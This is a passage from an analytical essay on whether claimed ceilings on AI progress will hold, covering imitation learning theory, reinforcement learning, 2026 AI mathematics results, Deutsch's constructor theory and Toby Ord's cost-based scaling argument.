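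In some fields, results can be checked, but only after a long wait. In the usual kind of reinforcement learning, as Sutskever explained to Patel, a model learns nothing from an attempt until someone grades the finished solution. A program's tests run in seconds, but a forecast about next year's election takes a year to grade, and a medical trial may have to follow patients for five years. More chips would not shorten either wait. Sutskever expects more use of value functions, which estimate partway through whether an attempt is going well. In chess, for example, losing a piece is an early sign of a bad move. A value function for medicine would itself have to learn from finished cases, so it could help a model learn more from a small number of outcomes, but those outcomes would still be needed.

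Robotics has no equivalent of the web. Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens are about 12 trillion words, which a person reading 200 words a minute without a break would finish in about 110,000 years. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote in 2025 of a "100,000-year data gap" for this reason. A thousand robots working day and night would need more than a century to record that many hours. The comparison is loose, since nobody knows how an hour of movement compares with an hour of reading. Simulators can generate robot data much faster, but they reproduce rigid objects better than cloth, liquids or the feel of a grip. Goldberg proposes using conventional engineering to get robots into paid work, where they would collect data. Villalobos and colleagues made a similar point in 2022 about self-driving cars, whose wide adoption would produce road video on an unprecedented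 scale.

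## Whether a system trained to imitate people can surpass them

Some critics argue that a model trained to predict human writing can become at best as capable as the people who wrote it. On this view, finding ten times more text would not raise the ceiling, because people would still have written most of it.

Pretraining pushes a model's predictions towards the frequencies in human text. Suppose the text records one chess player's games. A perfect copy would make each move as often as the player does, blunders included, so it would win equally often. More data or a bigger model would only bring the copy closer to the player. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves a similar limit for copying many players at once. If each player is equally likely to have supplied any given example, a perfect copy of the mixture gets the average of their scores, which can't exceed the best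 player's score.

The conclusion follows only if these premises hold:

- The system's goal is to match the demonstrator, so it gives each answer as often as the demonstrator would.
- It copies one person, or the average of a group.
- Nobody checks how its answers turn out and trains it on the results.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, pointed out in 2023 that predicting text can be harder than writing it. Anyone can multiply two prime numbers and write down the product followed by the primes, but a model that reads the product first has to factor it to predict the rest. A chemist can report a result she measured, while a model has to work it out. No model will succeed at factoring when the primes are large, so that example shows only that training can reward more skill than the writers had.

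### How a copier's mistakes add up

Most theory of imitation concerns how far a copy falls short. In behaviour cloning, a system learns from recordings of what an expert did in each situation. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell showed in 2010 that its losses can grow with the square of the task's length:

1. Suppose the clone makes a mistake in a fraction ε of the situations that the expert meets.
2. A mistake can take it somewhere the expert never went, where the recordings give no guidance. In the worst case it fails at every later step.
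3. If the task has T steps worth one point each, a mistake at step t costs about T − t points. Summed over all the steps, the expected loss is about εT²/2.

With ε = 0.1%, the clone loses about 5 points out of 100 on a 100-step task and about 370 out of 1,000 on a 1,000-step task.

A learner driver has this problem if she has only watched someone who never drifts out of the lane. In 2011 Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell proposed a remedy called DAgger. It lets the clone act, asks the expert what the clone should have done in the situations it reached, and adds these corrections to the training data. If the expert could recover from any mistake within three steps, the 1,000-step loss would fall from 370 points to about 3.

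Rajaraman and colleagues point out in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) that Ross and Bagnell's example of quadratic growth applies only to methods that treat the task as ordinary prediction, and that behaviour cloning solves the example perfectly after a single demonstration. They prove that for some tasks with S situations, T steps and N demonstrations, any learner loses at least about S·T²/N, even if it can question the expert as it goes. Questions don't help in these tasks because mistakes are irreversible. A learner that knows exactly how the environment responds to each action can do better by a factor of at least √T.

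Foster and colleagues, in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024), showed that the length of the task often matters much less. For an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, the reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Suppose the expert follows one of a million possible rulebooks. Record 1,000 episodes and pick any rulebook that agrees with all of them.
2. A rulebook that departs from the expert in 2% of episodes would agree with all 1,000 recordings with probability 0.98^1000, or about one in 600 million.
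3. Even with a million rulebooks to choose from, the chance that one this bad or worse survives is below 0.2%.
4. The clone therefore almost certainly behaves exactly like the expert in at least 98% of episodes. T appears nowhere in the calculation.

If an episode is simply won or lost, the imitator's loss doesn't depend on the episode's length, T. If each step earns a point, the loss grows in proportion to T. This result requires that the expert's policy is among the candidates and that longer tasks don't need more complex policies. Rajaraman and colleagues allow the expert to follow a different rule at every step, which adds another factor of T, so the loss again grows with T squared. Language models are closer to Foster's case because they use the same parameters for every token.

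These results bound how far below the expert a clone can end up, or how much a learner must lose on the worst tasks. They use the expert's score as the reference point, but none shows that a system can't exceed it.

### Compounding errors in language models

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a similar argument about language models in talks from 2023 onwards, multiplying success rates as in the earlier calculation for Tower of Hanoi moves. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, an answer of n tokens is right with probability (1 − e)^n. For 1,000 tokens and e = 0.1%, that probability is 37%. He concluded that models generating text one token at a time are doomed.

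LeCun's formula assumes that every token carries the same independent risk of error and that errors can't be corrected. The usual reply is that models can notice and correct their mistakes. Suppose a model goes off course with probability 0.1% per token and, once off course, gets back with probability 1% per token. As the text gets longer, the chance that the model is on course levels off at 0.01/(0.01 + 0.001), or about 91%. The formula is the special case in which the chance of recovery is zero.

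How often models recover from errors depends on the model and the task. In the Tower of Hanoi experiments of 2025, models tended to lose track of the disks and not recover. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra worked on one mathematical problem for 84 hours and produced a proof that passed a computer check. Such a long run would almost never succeed if the model could not correct its errors. However, Astra could test its steps with the proof checker as it worked, so this is evidence about a model that had a way to detect errors.

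Published writing contains few examples of people recovering from mistakes, because authors remove their false starts. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to recover. If training scores only the final answer, an attempt that includes a mistake and corrects it gets the same reward as one with no mistakes.

### How a copy can beat the people it copies

A system trained only to imitate people can be more accurate than each of them if it gives the most common answer instead of reproducing the frequencies it learned. If 25 independent judges are each right 60% of the time on yes/no questions, the majority is right whenever at least 13 of them are, which happens about 85% of the time. With 101 judges, the majority is right about 98% of the time. A model that had learned the judges' answers and drew one at random would be right 60% of the time, but if it always gave the most common answer,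 it would match the majority.

A setting called temperature controls how a program chooses among a model's options. At temperature 1, the program picks each option in proportion to its probability, and near 0 it almost always picks the most likely one. If players find the right move 40% of the time and spread their mistakes evenly among six blunders, a model trained to imitate them will almost always play the right move near temperature 0.

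Zhang and colleagues tested this in chess by training small transformers on human games from the website Lichess, after removing the games of players above a chosen rating. The models saw only the moves and results as text, not the board, the rules or the players' ratings. Each played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, losing if it failed to produce a legal move in five tries. At a temperature of 0.001, models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached ratings of about 1500. Most of the improvement from lowering the temperature came from a small number of positions, which is consistent with the model no longer reproducing the players' occasional blunders. It chose the move Stockfish rated best 30% of the time, up from 23% at temperature 1.

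The model trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random slips, but that a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2000-rated one in the same way. They also found less variety in the stronger players' moves. They caution that the effect only removes errors and gives no evidence that a model could find solutions beyond those of human experts.

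A majority vote doesn't correct errors that the voters share. If all 25 judges hold the same misconception, which makes them wrong on 20% of the questions, and each is right 75% of the time on the rest, then each is right 60% of the time overall. Adding more judges with the same misconception can't raise the majority's accuracy above 80%. Nearly every medical textbook of 1980 blamed stomach ulcers on stress and acid, and a model giving the most common answer would have done the same. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren found the bacterium that causes most ulcers by examining patients, and pooling textbooks would not have revealed it.

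A model trained to imitate another can also surpass it if its training data includes something new. Dettmers, who forecast an early end to scaling, described such a case in January 2026. His team's method, SERA, trains a 32-billion-parameter coding model on recordings of a stronger one, GLM 4.5-Air. They give the stronger model a correct program, choose a function at random and tell the model there is a bug somewhere downstream of it. The model finds something to improve, though often there is no bug. They turn its change into a bug report, have the model make a second change based on the report, and compare the two changes without running tests. Generating 7,000 recordings from one company's code would take 19 GPU-days.

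Trained on these recordings, the student matched its teacher on that code, and with enough recordings it surpassed the teacher. Dettmers explains that the recordings come from private code the teacher had never seen. Presumably the student stores in its parameters what the teacher had to look up each time. This is a developer's account of his own method, and it covers one narrow kind of work.

### Learning from results

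AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind published in 2017, learned without human demonstrations. The earlier AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had first learned to predict the moves in human games. AlphaGo Zero began with random moves and played only against itself. For each move, a search explored many continuations and usually found a better move than the network's first guess. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the search's choice and the game's winner. After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had beaten Lee.

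DeepMind also trained the same kind of network on expert human games for comparison. This network predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught network did, but the self-taught network beat it after a day of self-play.

Go has exact rules and a clear winner, and it allows unlimited practice. Most kinds of work don't meet these conditions. Researchers try to get the same benefit by using reinforcement learning on language models where some of the conditions hold, such as in mathematics and programming. They disagree about whether this gives a model new abilities or makes it use the ones it has more reliably.

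Yue and colleagues, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), argue for the second view. They gave models up to hundreds of attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt was right. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better than the pretrained models they started from when each had one attempt, but with many attempts the pretrained models caught up and often solved more. The pretrained models could already produce the solutions that the trained models found. Six popular training methods gave similar results, whereas learning from a stronger model's answers added new ways of reasoning.

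A language model gives every possible text some probability, so in a literal sense training can't add a solution that wasn't already there. But that probability can be so small that the model would never find the solution in practice. Suppose a proof needs 20 key steps and the pretrained model gets each one right 10% of the time. It would then find the whole proof once in 10^20 attempts. If training raises each step to 90%, the model succeeds about 12% of the time. One could call this drawing out an existing ability, but the model can now do something it effectively couldn't do before. Yue and colleagues studied problems that the pretrained model could solve within hundreds of attempts, so their test wouldn't show this kind of gain unless training had enabled the model to find such proofs.

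Reinforcement learning can only reward what a model sometimes does. The model would never succeed at the 20-step proof, so there would be nothing to reward. It solves a two-step problem once in 100 attempts, which is enough to learn from, and improving on short problems makes longer ones learnable too. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims that training on a planned sequence of tasks can take a model beyond the reasoning capacity it started with. In 2025, researchers at Nvidia reported that much longer training let a small model solve problems that the original model failed however many attempts it had. The results of Yue and colleagues therefore seem to reflect the training methods of early 2025 more than a limit on reinforcement learning.

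### Sutton and Silver's case for experience

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, and David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, think imitation is the wrong basis for future AI systems. In their 2025 essay "Welcome to the Era of Experience", they argued that the best human data would soon be used up, and that many valuable discoveries lie beyond what people now understand and so can't be found in anything they have written. They argued that future systems should learn mainly from the results of their own actions.

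They also object to training models on human ratings. A person who rates a recipe without cooking it judges whether it sounds good, so a better recipe that sounds odd gets a low score. A system trained this way, they wrote, can't discover strategies that the raters fail to appreciate, which puts a ceiling on its performance. They prefer signals from the world, such as exam results for a tutoring system or heart rate for a health assistant. (The ratings ceiling has a premise that a designer can change, by having someone cook the recipe.)

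Sutton went further on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that September. He said that language models learn what a person would say in a situation, whereas an intelligent agent learns what will happen. He argued that the models have no goal in the world, and so no standard for judging an action right or wrong, and that they don't learn from events after training ends. He therefore called them a dead end. Patel answered that imitation might still be a useful starting point to which experience could be added. Sutton doubted this because, in his experience, researchers who start from human knowledge get locked into it.

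### Unsolved mathematics in 2026

Open problems in mathematics are a good test of these positions because no human text contains the answers. In an early claim of success, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), an OpenAI vice president announced in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had instead found existing solutions in the literature that Thomas Bloom, who keeps the database of Erdős problems, didn't know about.

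Better-supported results followed in 2026. In May, OpenAI announced that a model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how often the same distance can occur among a set of points. In July, the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions and credited Claude Fable 5 with finding it. On 1 August, OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* and described each advance as resolving a long-standing problem or making substantial progress on one. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown acknowledged that the company had also tried other major problems without success, but according to eWeek's *OpenAI's New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*, the company didn't disclose how many.

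Without that number nobody can calculate a success rate. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that "Successes are announced and failures are not." They built a test for Epoch AI that reports both. Bloom chose 68 conjectures from the open Erdős problems for their interest and difficulty. A human solution to any of them had to merit a paper in a high-level journal. Each model gets one attempt, limited to $300 and 72 hours, to prove or disprove each conjecture in the proof checker Lean.

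| Test | Tried | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Erdős set, GPT-6 Astra, one attempt each | 68 | 2 |
| Erdős set, each of four other models | 68 | 0 |
| Erdős set, GPT-6 Astra, all attempts | 68 | 5 |
| Earlier proof-search agent on Erdős statements written in Lean | 353 | 9 |
| OpenAI's October release | About 4,000 | 372 groups of full or partial results |
| First Proof, second round, four AI systems | 10 | 7 by at least one system |

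The four models that solved nothing were GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5. Because of a pricing error, Astra's unsuccessful attempts in the main run actually cost $545 to $572 each. Epoch AI then made further attempts with larger budgets. Of the 63 conjectures that Astra never solved, 56 had two to five completed attempts each, for a total of 172. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 per solved conjecture.

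Astra may still be able to solve some of the unsolved conjectures. It solved two of the five in only one of three attempts. If its chance on a conjecture is one in three, it will fail three times in a row about 30% of the time. Having to write in Lean also makes the test harder than ordinary mathematics. OpenAI's unit distance proof takes 18 pages in prose, and the Lean version takes 1.2 million lines because a deep result it relies on was missing from Lean's library.

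On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unnamed internal model. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it claimed progress on about 9% of them. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), someone had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures by 29 October, many of them through this release.

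The release was uneven in quality. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported, and revised 14 others. A company representative said OpenAI had released about half the results without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. Researchers found results that others had already proved and explanations that made no sense, Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* reports. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a colleague who found the paper on one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it in the bin.

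### What the mathematics shows about imitation

These results refute the broad claim that a system whose training began with human text can't do anything people haven't managed. Problem 1 on Bloom's list, which dates from 1931, is to find how small the largest number in a set of n whole numbers can be if no two subsets have the same sum. For n = 4, the set 1, 2, 4, 8 works, and so does 3, 5, 6, 7, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest number must always be at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. Astra showed that no such fraction exists. Its answer to problem 74, which concerns colouring infinite networks, also contradicted what Erdős and two colleagues had suspected. A model that only repeated the majority opinion of mathematicians would have given Erdős's answer in both cases.

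But the results don't show that these systems are better mathematicians than people. An open problem is one that people haven't solved, so a list of open problems leaves out any problem that people have solved and the AI can't. The First Proof project uses problems that mathematicians have solved but whose solutions they haven't published. In its second round, expert referees gave a passing grade to at least one of four AI systems on seven of the ten problems. No system passed on the other three, though a person had solved each of them.

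Many of the solutions recombine human ideas. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer writes that one of his favourite tricks, along with two papers that use it, appears in OpenAI's "deeply creative" solutions to two very different problems. Quanta Magazine reports that an earlier AI solution drew on a branch of mathematics that no one had successfully applied to the problem, and that related techniques solved other important problems within days. In these cases, the model combined human ideas in a way that people had missed, which goes further than the error removal in the chess study. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that experts may need time to tell a significant new idea from a repackaging of old ones.

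Nobody outside the laboratories can say how much pretraining, reinforcement learning and computation each contributed. OpenAI researchers who built an earlier model for the Mathematical Olympiad told Scientific American that letting it work for hours instead of minutes had produced surprising gains. It is also unclear how much people helped. Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge, who had been working on the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids, alleged that OpenAI had used their ideas in the solution it claimed in September, which OpenAI denies.

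Sutton and Silver can point out that the successes came in mathematics, where software can check whether an attempt worked and laboratories can therefore train on the results. But the systems also began by imitating people, and no laboratory appears to have reached this level without human text. This counts against Sutton's claim, which Patel disputed, that starting from imitation is a dead end. There is much less evidence for work whose outcome nobody can quickly check.

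Mathematics includes some of that work too. Adamczewski and Bloom note that their test measures solving problems, not finding them, and quote the mathematician Daniel Litt's remark that "discovering the statements of crucial lemmas is often much more difficult than proving them". Lean can check a proof but not whether a question was worth asking. For now, mathematicians judge that themselves, and a model trained on their judgements would face the ceiling that Silver and Sutton describe. They could instead wait to see which questions lead to further results, but for some of Erdős's questions that took decades.

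## What the diffraction case does and does not show about AI

People who expect AI to get past every claimed ceiling sometimes cite the microscope. Written out, their argument has four steps:

1. For more than a century, scientists accepted Abbe's diffraction limit as the end of what a light microscope could resolve.
2. Microscopists then passed it by dropping assumptions in its derivation.
3. The ceilings people claim for AI also rest on assumptions.
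4. So AI will pass them too.

The historical account of the diffraction limit is accurate, and it shows that a bound can be correctly derived, widely believed for a century, and still not apply to a later instrument.

Step 3 is true but proves little, because every derivation rests on assumptions, even one that starts from the speed of light. The important question is whether a designer can change any of them. A laboratory can train on something other than public text, and a model can write down its working instead of answering in one pass. But no designer can raise Shannon's capacity for a given channel or predict a fair coin better than chance. The diffraction case is therefore a guide only to AI ceilings that someone has already shown to depend, like Abbe's limit, on assumptions a designer can change.

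Step 4 then jumps from "someone could change this assumption" to "someone will". Betzig knew in 1995 which assumption he wanted to drop, but he had to wait for other people to find a protein that let him drop it.

Unlike optics, AI also faces several claimed limits at once. If progress requires overcoming five of them by some date, and each has an 80% chance of being overcome in time, the chance of overcoming all five is 0.8^5, or 33%. That figure is too low if developers can make up for one limit by making more progress on another, for example by using a larger model to compensate for scarce text.

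### Limits that nobody passed

The diffraction limit is famous partly because people got past it. As a made-up example, suppose people propose 100 limits and designers later get past 20 of them. If all 20 become well known but only 8 of the other 80 do, a reader who judges by the well-known cases will put the failure rate at 71% instead of 20%.

Perpetual motion is the clearest of the missing stories. Inventors tried for centuries to build a machine that runs without fuel. In 1775 the Paris Academy of Sciences announced that it would no longer examine such machines, or attempts to square the circle, double the cube or trisect the angle. The mathematical questions were still open, and physicists settled on the conservation of energy only in the 1840s. The Academy based its decision largely on decades of worthless submissions, and it turned out to be right about all four problems.

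Some attempts to signal faster than light were as ingenious as Hell's microscope. In quantum mechanics, measuring one of a pair of linked photons changes what one can predict about the other, however far away it is. This sends no message, because the person holding the other photon sees only random results. In the early 1980s the physicist Nick Herbert proposed using a laser to copy the distant photon many times, so that its holder could study the copies and work out which measurement the sender had made. In 1982 William Wootters and Wojciech Zurek, and separately Dennis Dieks, proved that no device can exactly copy an unknown quantum state, which quantum mechanics had always implied but nobody had derived.

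The selection problem doesn't show that most AI ceilings will hold, because people also forget wrong predictions that something was impossible. Estimating how often claimed limits hold would require a list of them drawn up before anyone knew the outcomes, and nobody appears to have compiled one for AI.

### Deutsch's thesis

The strongest case for optimism doesn't need the analogy. The physicist David Deutsch (2012), in *Constructor Theory*, calls a task possible if the laws of nature set no limit, short of perfection, on how accurately something could perform it and on how well that thing could keep its ability to do so. Every other task is impossible. He argues that there is nothing in between:

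1. Take a task that no law of nature forbids, and suppose that some obstacle still prevents people from doing it.
2. The obstacle may be what he calls parochial, meaning that people lack the knowledge or the wealth. Then the task is still possible.
3. Otherwise it is an obstacle that nobody could overcome whatever they learned. But a true statement of that kind would itself be a law of nature.
4. That contradicts the starting point, so the right knowledge is always enough.

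In an essay on the Oxford Martin School's website, Deutsch applies a similar argument to AI. He concludes that artificial general intelligence must be possible because a computer can in principle emulate anything physical objects do. Landgrebe and Smith dispute that premise, but anyone who accepts it can't claim that human-level AI is impossible in principle.

His thesis also sets a useful standard for sceptics. A valid argument that a task is impossible, he writes, must ultimately rely on some law of nature. He lists disputes that never met this standard, including those over aeroplanes, nuclear power, controlled fusion and how long Moore's law can continue, and thinks they reflected the participants' intuitions more than science. Most forecasts of when AI will stop improving also fail to meet this standard.

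There are two ways to explain why a perpetual motion machine won't work: an axle exerts too little torque on a wheel, or the machine would violate a conservation law. Deutsch points out that both explanations are true, but an inventor who knows only the first may waste years modifying the machine. Similarly, the claim that language models will fail because they run out of text identifies an obstacle to one approach, but doesn't show that a modified approach would fail.

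The thesis is weaker than it seems, though, because people don't know everything the laws of nature forbid. In 1981 a physicist could have said that no known result ruled out Herbert's device. Some AI task today may likewise be impossible even though no known result rules it out. An unproven conjecture such as P ≠ NP might be proved, and there may be bounds on learning that nobody has thought of.

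The answer also depends on the resources allowed for the task. Deutsch's example is making gold out of hydrogen. Starting from one gram of hydrogen, making a kilogram of gold requires at least 9 × 10^16 joules, by E = mc², or about 25 terawatt-hours. The laws of physics forbid the task with less energy than that, but may allow it with that much or somewhat more. A fuller statement of the thesis from his book, quoted in the reader's notes *The Beginning of Infinity by David Deutsch*, covers any transformation "to be performed in a given time with given resources". So it could be possible to train a system that surpasses every human expert, but not with the electricity available in 2030.

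The thesis also implies nothing about when anything will happen. Another set of notes on *The Beginning of Infinity* gives Deutsch's example of a simple fusion reactor, which physicists believe no law forbids, so building one is only a matter of knowing how. Physicists have been trying to learn how since the 1950s, and no fusion plant yet supplies a grid. On AI, the Oxford Martin School essay states that the search for general intelligence had made "no progress whatever" in six decades. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, a summary of one of his talks, records his view that artificial general intelligence is inevitable but very hard, and that there is no sign it is imminent.

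### How long AI ceilings have lasted

Microscopists took more than a century to get past Abbe's limit. Some claims about AI have failed much sooner, and this table lists examples with their dates.

| Claim | Made | What happened | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-quality text will run out around 2024 (Epoch) | October 2022 | The same researchers moved the date to 2028 | 20 months |
| Accumulating errors doom models that write one token at a time (LeCun) | 2023 | In 2026 GPT-6 Astra worked for 84 hours and produced a proof that passed a computer check | About 3 years |
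| FrontierMath problems will resist AI for several years at least (Tao) | November 2024 | Astra scored 98% on a harder set in September 2026 | 22 months |
| Pretraining in its familiar form will end (Sutskever) | December 2024 | Held at OpenAI for a time, but not at Google or Anthropic | Unclear |
| AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at geopolitical forecasting (Narayanan and Kapoor) | April 2025 | AI drew roughly level with the best people in summer 2026 | Still standing |

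FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. The 98% figure comes from *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the model.

The pretraining row is the most instructive because the ceiling seemed confirmed at first. In February 2025, two months after Sutskever's talk, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, a large pretrained model that many people found disappointing. According to Transformer, an analyst at Epoch AI believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic. OpenAI then used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* attributes this to market pressure, since a larger run would have taken more time, and says the next flagship would probably use more than GPT-4.5. OpenAI hasn't published the total for Astra, but PC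 Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called it the company's first training run on more than 100,000 GPUs.

These short lifetimes don't mean that claimed AI limits usually last two years. A claim made in 2024 can't have lasted longer than that by now, so a list of failures drawn up today can include only the claims that failed quickly, not those that will fail later. The text forecast also failed simply because it underestimated how much good text already existed.

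The table does show that well-informed people have underestimated how soon AI would overcome some obstacles. One likely reason is the amount of effort going into AI. Hell pursued an unpopular idea with a small group, while several of the world's richest companies are paying thousands of people to get around the limits on AI.

### Forethought's estimate of the remaining room

If physics set the only limits, AI could still improve a great deal. In its note on the energy efficiency of chips, Forethought also makes estimates for everything else that could increase effective compute, which is computation adjusted for better algorithms. An algorithm that needs half the arithmetic for the same result doubles effective compute.

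| Source of improvement | Orders of magnitude | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Software | About 12 | Comparison with human learning |
| Chip technology | About 6 | Landauer's bound |
| Chip production on Earth | About 5 | AI's share of electricity, and solar power |
| Total | About 23 | |

Capturing all the sun's energy in space would add about 9 more. Forethought sets aside human constraints and warns that diminishing returns or regulation could slow progress long before any physical limit does.

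The software figure is the largest and has the weakest support:

1. A person's lifetime learning takes about 10^24 FLOP.
2. GPT-6, which was still hypothetical in March 2025, would take 10^29. This assumes that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-6 would be as large as the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4.
3. If GPT-6 were as useful per computation as a human brain, it would have needed 100,000 times as much training as a person. So software has at least 5 orders of magnitude left.
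4. People are not optimal learners either. They spend little of their lives on focused study, and evolution designed their brains by blind search. Forethought relies on an estimate by Davidson and Houlden that this adds 4 to 10 orders of magnitude, for a total of 9 to 15 and a midpoint of 12.

The second premise is out of date. OpenAI has released a GPT-6, and outside estimates for models of its generation are well below 10^29 FLOP. In *Model Size Scaling in 2023-2031*, Nesov informally estimates that pretraining the largest 2026 models takes 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, and expects runs of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP only in 2031. If a model trained with 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP were as useful per computation as a brain, the gap in step 3 would be 3 orders of magnitude instead of 5, and the midpoint for software would be 10.

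The figure for human learning is uncertain by a similar amount. It corresponds to a brain that does 10^15 FLOP per second for about 30 years. Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 review of estimates of the brain's computation found that one of the main methods gave anything from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second. The figure also leaves out evolution, which gave people brains that learn quickly from few examples. Engineers would have to find an equally good starting point themselves, though only once.

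Forethought's estimate for chip production depends on an equally extreme assumption. It multiplies a hundredfold rise in AI's share of electricity by a 3,000-fold rise in total energy capture, achieved with solar power. The world now uses about 20 terawatts, so 3,000 times as much is 60,000 terawatts, at least half of the sunlight that reaches the Earth's surface. Without the 3,000-fold rise, chip production adds 2 orders of magnitude instead of 5.

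Even with these corrections, known physics leaves a great deal of room for effective compute to grow. If the total were ten billion times smaller, it would still be 13 orders of magnitude rather than 23. But this does not tell us how much capability could grow. Ord notes in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026) that, on the best-known scaling laws, computation has to double about 20 times to halve a model's loss. Twenty-three orders of magnitude is about 76 doublings, which would halve the loss fewer than four times. Nobody knows what a model with a loss that low could do.

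### Ord's case that cost binds first

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks that money will run out much sooner than physics. He compares three ways of spending computation: on pretraining, on reinforcement learning, and on inference, which is the computation a model uses each time it answers. The argument in Ord, *How Well Does RL Scale?*, posted in October 2025, relies mostly on charts that OpenAI published with its reasoning models:

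1. Giving the o1 model 100 times more inference raised its score on AIME, a mathematics competition, from about 20% to 80%.
2. Giving it 100 times more reinforcement learning raised the score only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% takes 10,000 times more.
3. A chart for the next model, o3, fits this. Its score rose from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.
4. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times more pretraining. Two earlier studies found that 100 times more training is worth about 1,000 times more inference. Since reinforcement learning needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference, a step of that size would take 1,000,000 times more reinforcement learning.

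Ord argues that reinforcement learning has been worthwhile for companies despite these poor returns, but only because it started as a tiny share of training computation. If reinforcement learning takes 1% as much computation as pretraining, making it ten times larger raises the total by about 9%. Once the two are equal, the same increase makes the total 5.5 times larger. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had reached that point in July 2025.

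A millionfold increase over Grok 4 would mean replacing each of its 200,000 GPUs with five new 200,000-GPU data centres and using five years of the world's electricity. Ord considers that infeasible. A revised version, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, allows for "another jump or two" from a further 10- or 100-fold increase, after which cheap gains would end.

### Replies to Ord

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that more inference often gives better value than more reinforcement learning. But it questions the 10,000-fold figure because the figure comes from a few points on charts whose horizontal axis had no numbers. Ord's revised version partly answers this objection with a labelled copy of the o1 chart, which confirms the range.

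The other part is harder to answer. The charts describe the training methods OpenAI used in 2024, when reinforcement learning was such a small part of the cost that the company had little reason to make it efficient. In one much smaller experiment, a newer method had more than twice the slope of a common one.

That matters because the slope is in an exponent. If the slope doubles, the required increase falls to its square root, so 1,000,000 becomes 1,000. Based on Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train Grok 4, a thousandfold increase would mean a training run of 5 × 10^29 FLOP. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that chip supply would allow training runs of between 10^29 and 5 × 10^30 FLOP by 2030. A better algorithm could therefore make the increase in Ord's calculation very expensive rather than infeasible.

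The price of a given ability also falls after a model first reaches it. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, but its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year. Epoch AI estimates that prices generally fall very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year, so a task that costs $50,000 when AI first manages it could cost $500 two years later. It also notes that benchmarks may overstate the abilities of small, cheap models. The falling prices answer Ord's point about whether high costs persist, but the first user of each new ability still has to pay them.

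Better algorithms and hardware count against his conclusion even if spending stops growing. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, an online reply, estimates gains of about 3-fold a year from algorithms and 1.4-fold from hardware, which together give a tenfold gain every 1.6 years. At that pace, effective compute grows a millionfold in just under ten years. The estimate is optimistic because developers find better algorithms partly by running experiments, which also need compute.

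Ord's position is more moderate than his million-fold figure suggests. In the discussion thread, he compares AI to Moore's law, whose long rise may be a series of S-curves, in which each technique improves quickly and then levels off as another takes over. He allows that new techniques may arrive but doubts they will always do so on time. He expects scaling's contribution to AI progress to halve, with "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026".

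Astra's results in 2026 are therefore compatible with his forecast, but they count against his suggestion that developers might be losing the ability to turn more computation into more intelligence. OpenAI credits Astra partly to large investments in pretraining, the form of scaling that Ord described as stalled.

Whether cost limits scaling also depends on income. OpenAI has published charts in which its computation and revenue both roughly triple every year, and it argues that each drives the other. Ord doubts that tripling computation reliably triples revenue, and thinks it more likely that revenue determines how much computation the company can afford. In either case, cost does not limit scaling while revenue keeps tripling, but it will once revenue grows more slowly than the cost of the next model.

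### What would show that a limit is binding

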